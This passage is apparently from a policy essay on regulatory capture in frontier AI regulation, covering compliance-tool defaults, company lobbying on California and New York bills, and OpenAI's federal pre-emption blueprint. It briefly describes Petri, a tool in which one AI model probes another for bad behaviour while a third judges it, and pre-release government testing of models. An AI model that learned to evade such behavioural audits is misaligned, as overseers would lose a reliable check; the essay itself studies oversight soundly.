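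Most users of a compliance tool will keep its default settings. A small developer may have no one who knows enough to question them, and an auditor will find it easier to compare reports that use the same settings. The supplier of a popular tool can therefore influence how companies comply without sitting on a standards committee, as the advertising industry did with its consent format for websites.

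In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect, a free tool for testing AI models. Each test has a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. Developers can change each part and share their tests.

Inspect helps challengers, which can run tests in the same framework as a government institute without building their own framework. It also gives the institute influence, because people who want others to run their tests have a reason to write them for Inspect. But the institute doesn't sell AI models, so its influence isn't capture by the industry, and anyone can read the code and object to a setting.

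AI companies also release free tests. Anthropic's Petri, for example, uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour and a third to judge the conversation. A challenger that uses Petri saves the cost of developing such a test. Unless it changes the settings, it also adopts Anthropic's ideas about which behaviour is bad and how serious it is. Anthropic's own models would tend to score well if Anthropic had trained them with those ideas in mind.

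*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies' evaluation methods can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. That is possible, but publishing a tool is not capture. To meet the second part of the test, a regulator would have to adopt the tool and overlook dangers that the law was meant to cover. A regulator can reduce that risk by accepting results from several tools and choosing the important settings itself.

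Companies' written policies can become defaults in much the same way. Kris Shrishak, a researcher who took part in European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page, so those who already have a policy "can set the frame". In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match California's law and the EU code on subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and incident response. Although the framework is a compliance document rather than a lobbying proposal, it would make sense for a challenger's AI agent, told to draft a similar document, to start from it.

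A challenger that copies the market leader's policy saves money but may end up with commitments suited to a company many times its size. An agent could just as easily compare every published framework and point out where they differ. Which of these challengers get depends on how vendors design their products.

### What companies asked lawmakers to do

In 2024, most of the largest AI developers opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures for very expensive models and let the state sue over serious harm. One would expect these developers to support safety laws if the laws mainly protected them.

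OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Anthropic first asked for changes, such as limiting penalties when no harm had occurred. After lawmakers made several of those changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

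Like OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did start-ups in a letter organised by the investor Y Combinator. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The veto could be a case of corrosive capture, since the industry pushed for a weaker outcome and got it. But the governor said he vetoed the bill because it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones could also be dangerous. Some academics and members of Congress had also opposed the bill. It is therefore hard to show how much the companies' letters mattered, or that the public interest required this bill.

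The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Their main fears were that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or too much emphasis on some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy.

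These interviews show what informed people suspected two years ago, before any of the current state laws had passed. They can't show that companies caused a particular change. Newer research uses public documents, which could help show this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how public comments bring evidence to regulators, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings.

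Companies' positions changed when lawmakers turned to disclosure rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked the governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or agreed to federal testing. OpenAI's proposal would have saved any developer that could sign the code from duplicating work, but the federal route was easier for a company that already had a testing agreement.

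New York's RAISE Act met stronger resistance. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the bill. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed basing a federal law on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, praised all three states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

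OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now supports rules that require a yearly framework or audit. One explanation is Macedoni and Weinberger's point that large firms favour strict rules that mostly raise fixed costs. A developer's possible liability under SB 1047 would have grown with the use of its models, while a yearly framework or audit costs much the same however many customers the developer has.

A simpler explanation, however, is that a federal law with the same contents as the state laws would have added little to OpenAI's costs, especially if it replaced them. By June 2026 OpenAI already had to obey California's law, New York's was due to take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois bill was close to becoming law.

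### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. (The exemption covers the full duties; smaller frontier developers still have the light ones.)

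General arguments about AI make the accusation plausible. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies they oversee. Regulators then turn to those companies for expertise. These conditions describe frontier AI well, but they would hold equally if Anthropic's motives were entirely good.

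SB 53's revenue threshold is strong evidence that the law was not designed to keep out challengers. A company with that aim would want the burden to fall on newcomers, but the law puts most of it on established developers. Anthropic was also much smaller than Google or Meta in 2025, so the same compliance costs took a larger share of its revenue.

Anthropic could still benefit indirectly, because it was already publishing a safety framework and had less to change than a competitor without one. That advantage is over other large developers and should shrink as they catch up. Of the three things Carpenter and Moss ask for, the record clearly shows only that Anthropic acted to support the law. Nobody has shown that SB 53 moved policy away from the public interest, or that Anthropic intended it to.

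*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, argues that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones as barriers to competitors. The risk may therefore come less from companies' support for a bill than from how regulators interpret it in the years afterwards, when few people are watching.

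### What a federal law could change

Under OpenAI's blueprint, once a comprehensive federal law on frontier risks is in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks, which is called pre-emption. Suppose ten states each require $1 million of paperwork a year, and a single federal law would require $2 million. Pre-emption would save every covered developer $8 million a year, which is 1.6 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.016 per cent for one with $50 billion.

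Compliance software weakens that argument, because AI agents are good at adapting one set of facts to ten similar forms. If they cut the cost of all paperwork by 90%, pre-emption would save $0.8 million instead of $8 million. The case for overriding the states would then have to rest on other costs, such as those of meeting conflicting safety requirements.

The public could lose if pre-emption takes effect before the federal safeguards work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* finds that the blueprint describes pre-emption in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress, at OpenAI's urging, adopted only pre-emption, that would come close to corrosive capture. Lawmakers would prevent this if they kept to OpenAI's stated condition that a comprehensive federal law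 come first.

The blueprint would also require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Shakeel, a commentator whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, pointed out that it is unclear what should happen if the tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release.

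The centre would have no veto, which is reassuring for competition. Stigler's airline regulator could keep newcomers out because they needed its permission. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can fly. A regulator with that authority could do more to stop a dangerous model, but it could also block a challenger if it were slow or captured.

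Another part of OpenAI's proposal could hurt challengers even without a veto. Federal agencies could not use frontier models that hadn't undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". The blueprint lets a developer release its model if the centre runs out of time, but doesn't extend that exception to government purchases. A challenger stuck in the queue could sell to the public but still lose federal customers to a competitor whose model the centre had tested first, even if the challenger's compliance software had finished all the paperwork months before.
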